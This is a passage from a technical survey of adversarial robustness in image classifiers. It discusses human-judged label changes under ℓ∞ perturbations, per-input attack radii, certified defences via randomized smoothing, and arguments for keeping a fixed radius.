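The researchers altered MNIST digits to change which digit people see, while keeping each change within an ℓ∞ limit. For 100 images, an automated method used small rotations and shifts to line up the image and a similar image of another digit, then changed the first to look more like the second. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

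| ℓ∞ limit | Automated attack | Hand-made images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. On the automated images for that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the hand-made images. The proof was correct, but the behaviour it certified, keeping the original label, was wrong for many of these images.

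Networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often on the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues found some of this effect even in networks trained at radii below 0.1. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The neighbourhood-preserving classifier does not solve this problem. The closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞. If we treat the training images as the whole support, the classifier has a robustness radius of at least about 0.37 at each of them. This is larger than 0.3, the perturbation size at which people gave some images a different label. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite data set of tidy, centred digits might not contain these altered images. We therefore cannot use distances between data points to determine where the true label changes.

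A better metric would help, but finding one is hard. If a metric placed every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class, 1-nearest neighbour would classify perfectly given one example per class. Constructing such a metric is therefore as hard as solving the original task.

The problem also appears at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. By their labels, 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the original class, and on 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

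The study was small, and its labellers were not independent. But if their labels are roughly right, the 100% ceiling computed from CIFAR-10 training images is too high for a classifier meant to agree with people. The study estimates human accuracy on the attacked images at about 90%, assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network did. People could still recognize most of the images the network got wrong, so invalid images explain only some of its errors.

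### Radii that depend on the input

Some methods vary the radius across inputs during training. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others, and gives each training image its own radius. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses, for each input, the largest radius at which it can certify the current network, up to a preset maximum. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks examples by the network's confidence and uses the ranking to set the radius.

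In PUMA, Maroto and Frossard weaken attacks on images close to an existing network's decision boundary. The best version raised ordinary accuracy by 3.5 percentage points with almost the same robust accuracy. All these methods set the radius using a network's own predictions, so errors in those predictions can also make the radius wrong.

Chowdhury and Urner instead use the data to set a radius for each training point. Each point gets a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest training point with a different label, so balls with different labels cannot overlap. They add random points from the balls to the training set and prove that 1-nearest neighbour trained on this larger set still approaches perfect accuracy, provided that every input has a definite label. With noisy labels, a large sample would put a wrongly labelled point close to almost every input, and the radii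 would shrink towards zero. Pruning first would prevent this, but it requires a fixed r.

The permitted change can also depend on direction. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a change moves an image towards other classes, relative to the distance at which the label changes in that direction. A heavy blur can then count as a small threat even though an equally large change towards another class counts as a serious one. The true labelling is always robust under the exact measure, but computing that measure requires knowing the true labelling.

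The practical version uses 50 representative training images per class and assumes that the label changes halfway between an image and each representative. At its natural threshold, it permits exactly the changes that leave the changed image at least as close to the original as to any representative. This is essentially the region V_x, estimated from a sample, so it can also include changes that alter the true label.

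Varying the radius makes certification harder. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and predicts the most common class. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common class has probability p, the prediction stays the same for any perturbation with ℓ2 norm less than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy.

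Choosing σ separately for each input can invalidate the robustness proof, because an adversary who changes the input might also change σ. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises this concern about earlier methods. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses it by also certifying the choice of σ. The final radius is the smaller of the radius within which σ stays constant and the radius within which the prediction stays constant.

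The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier for the last row but not for the others.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for every input | 87% | 57% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 for every input | 73% | 49% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 for every input | 48% | 32% | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| Chosen for each input | 71% | 45% | 34% | 18% | 9% |

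Choosing the noise level σ for each input gives reasonable results across the whole range of radii, which no fixed σ does. But for every radius in the table up to 1.25, some fixed σ does better. So if we know the radius we need to defend against, we may not need to adapt σ to each input.

### The case for a fixed radius

A fixed radius describes what the adversary can do, whereas V_x describes what is easy to defend. An adversary who can change every pixel by 8/255 can still do so when two classes are close together. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines the perturbation ball as the set of points the adversary may choose, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the norm and radius as part of the robustness specification. Under this view, the radius could vary because some inputs are easier to tamper with, but not because some are harder to classify.

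We can also fix r before training and test every classifier against it. The regions V_x, by contrast, depend on the unknown distribution, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri could estimate them in their simulation only because they had designed the data. A shared radius also makes results comparable, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR. A proof of robustness also needs a stated radius, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) stresses the value of such proofs where failures could endanger lives.

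The true label can still change inside the ball of radius r. To avoid this, evaluators can choose r below the distance at which people start to change their labels, or exclude images whose true label has changed from the test. If that distance varies greatly between inputs, a single r that is safe for all of them may be too small to be useful.

A fixed radius also lets us give up some accuracy for security on purpose. In the three-point example, the optimal classifier for r = 1 is right on 90% of inputs with or without an attack of that size. The neighbourhood-preserving classifier is right on 100% without an attack and 45% under one. If the adversary picks inputs to attack at random, the r-optimal classifier makes fewer errors once the adversary attacks more than about 18% of them.

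Chowdhury and Urner use the margin rate to identify when this choice arises. It is the share of inputs within r of the neighbourhood-preserving classifier's boundary. If the margin rate is at most ε, that classifier's robust error is within ε of the lowest possible, and any r-optimal classifier's ordinary error is within ε of the Bayes optimal error. They also show that the two classifiers can disagree on half the inputs when r is slightly above the largest radius that meets this condition. In the three-point example, the margin rate is zero for r below 0.1 and 55% just above it. Below 0.1, a classifier can have both full accuracy and full astuteness, but protecting against r = 1 means giving up the 10% of inputs at 0.
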